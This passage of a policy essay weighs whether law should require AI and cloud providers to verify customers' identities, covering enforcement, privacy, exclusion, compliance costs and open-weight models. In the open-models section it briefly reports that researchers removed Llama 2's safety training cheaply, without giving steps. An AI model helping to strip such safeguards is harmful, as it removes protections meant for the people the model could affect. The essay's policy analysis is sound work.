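Careful checks can drive customers away, as some developers' complaints about OpenAI's ID check suggest. If the law required every provider to do the same check, none could attract customers by skipping it. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies judge their risks relative to those of competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards.

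Egan and Heim argue that the law should require companies that sell computing power to check their customers, and note that Microsoft's Brad Smith has called for similar checks. Microsoft can afford to comply more easily than a small competitor, so it has a commercial interest in such a rule. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that public bodies decide who may use which systems, with open access to weak models and stricter checks for more capable ones. A regulator would also audit the evidence for putting a model in a particular tier, so its maker couldn't get lighter rules just by calling it educational.

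One objection is that a US law would only move the problem abroad. When the Commerce Department first asked for comments in 2021, some respondents warned that the power to cut off accounts would drive foreign customers to foreign cloud companies. Egan and Heim want other countries to adopt matching standards, as countries did for banks. Allison and Triolo suggest that developers report to their own governments, which could then share selected information. Either approach would take years to negotiate, and China would be the hardest country to include.

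A duty also achieves little if nobody enforces it. US regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules for banks between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reports rose sharply, but customers became more evasive.

Another argument for legislation is that providers may need legal permission to warn each other about bad customers. Someone who spreads a project over five companies may look harmless to each of them. Egan and Heim point out that US antitrust law may restrict competitors from sharing the information that would reveal the pattern, and recommend that the government publish guidance on what is allowed. This is a good argument for clearer rules on sharing, but not for compulsory identity checks, because Congress could let providers exchange evidence of fraud, with a procedure for correcting mistakes, without requiring those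 checks.

### Privacy, exclusion and cost

Some critics doubt that customer checks would stop the people they target. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, supports the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but argues that the proposed measures are too flawed to work. Other respondents said that skilled hackers would evade identity checks, and the thousands of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found suggest that many would. The best reply is that checks make replacement accounts more expensive, which helps monitoring even when the checks fail.

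French AI experts warned in a report to President Macron that the American reporting scheme threatened privacy and trade secrets. Egan and Heim reply that cloud companies already know how much computing power each customer uses, so a scheme based on that number needs no access to customers' data. Their reply holds for a few companies training enormous models, but not for thousands of API developers who would have to hand over passports and photos of their faces.

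A law could also protect developers' privacy better than the current voluntary checks do. OpenAI and Anthropic can already demand ID, and no US law specific to these checks sets a deadline for deleting the images. A new law could set one and forbid providers from using the images for anything else. The Commerce Department asked whether to require secure deletion for accounts that turned out to be purely American.

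Foreign governments, like individual developers, worry about exclusion. Allison and Triolo report that some of America's partners already felt too dependent on its cloud companies, and might be wary of letting the US government cut off AI customers without explaining how it decides. The French experts feared that the scheme would "reinforce American dominance". The department responded by promising to investigate before it restricted anyone, but this may not reassure a foreign company, which would have to trust the investigators.

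The proposal would have required cloud companies to say how they would help legitimate customers who failed verification. That is better for those customers than some current practice; OpenAI, for example, says nobody can manually override its result. But the penalties in such a law matter as much as the appeals. If providers can be fined for accepting a bad developer but not for refusing a good one, they will refuse too many good ones, much as banks that fear fines report too many customers. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by protecting providers that followed the required steps and by requiring providers to publish how many refusals they reverse.

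Most respondents to the proposal in 2021 feared compliance would be expensive. The cost would have fallen on many companies besides Amazon and Microsoft, because the proposal covered many kinds of internet services. Most members of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a trade body for providers of these services, are small or medium-sized, according to its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024).

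The department offered to let American resellers adopt the identification programme of the cloud company that supplied them. Lawmakers could allow the same for AI. Few companies make frontier models, so the small businesses affected would mainly be gateways and resellers. A gateway with three employees could send a developer to Anthropic's identity check and store only the result. This would save money, though it would make the gateway dependent on a supplier that may also be its competitor.

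### Models that anyone can download

A duty on sellers to check customers can't cover people who run an open-weight model on their own computers, and those people can also remove the model's safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who removed the safety training from one version of Meta's Llama 2 with under $200 of computing power.

The paper concludes that companies shouldn't publish the files of the most capable models. For some less capable models, it suggests making people register before they download the files. Registration would create a record of who got the original, but one approved person could post a copy for everyone else.

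Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face, a site that distributes model files, favour open models, which have large benefits. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company, and researchers can adapt one to a language that commercial providers neglect. In 2024, a US government review found that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open models, but recommended building the capacity to watch for new dangers.

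Some customer checks are still useful even though open models exist. Large open models need expensive hardware, so many users pay a company to run them, and a law could require that company to check its customers. But a determined user could rent servers and install the model themselves. Checks are most useful for capabilities that downloadable models don't yet have, because a refused customer then has fewer alternatives.

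The Commerce Department expected to give cloud companies a year to comply after it issued a final rule. If a downloadable model could match today's hacking models at writing attacks on software within that year, a law that named those models would take effect too late to keep the capability from anyone. Lawmakers could instead require checks for any dangerous capability that isn't yet freely available, and drop the requirement once it is. A regulator would then have to keep testing new open models and update its list of restricted capabilities about as often as companies release them.
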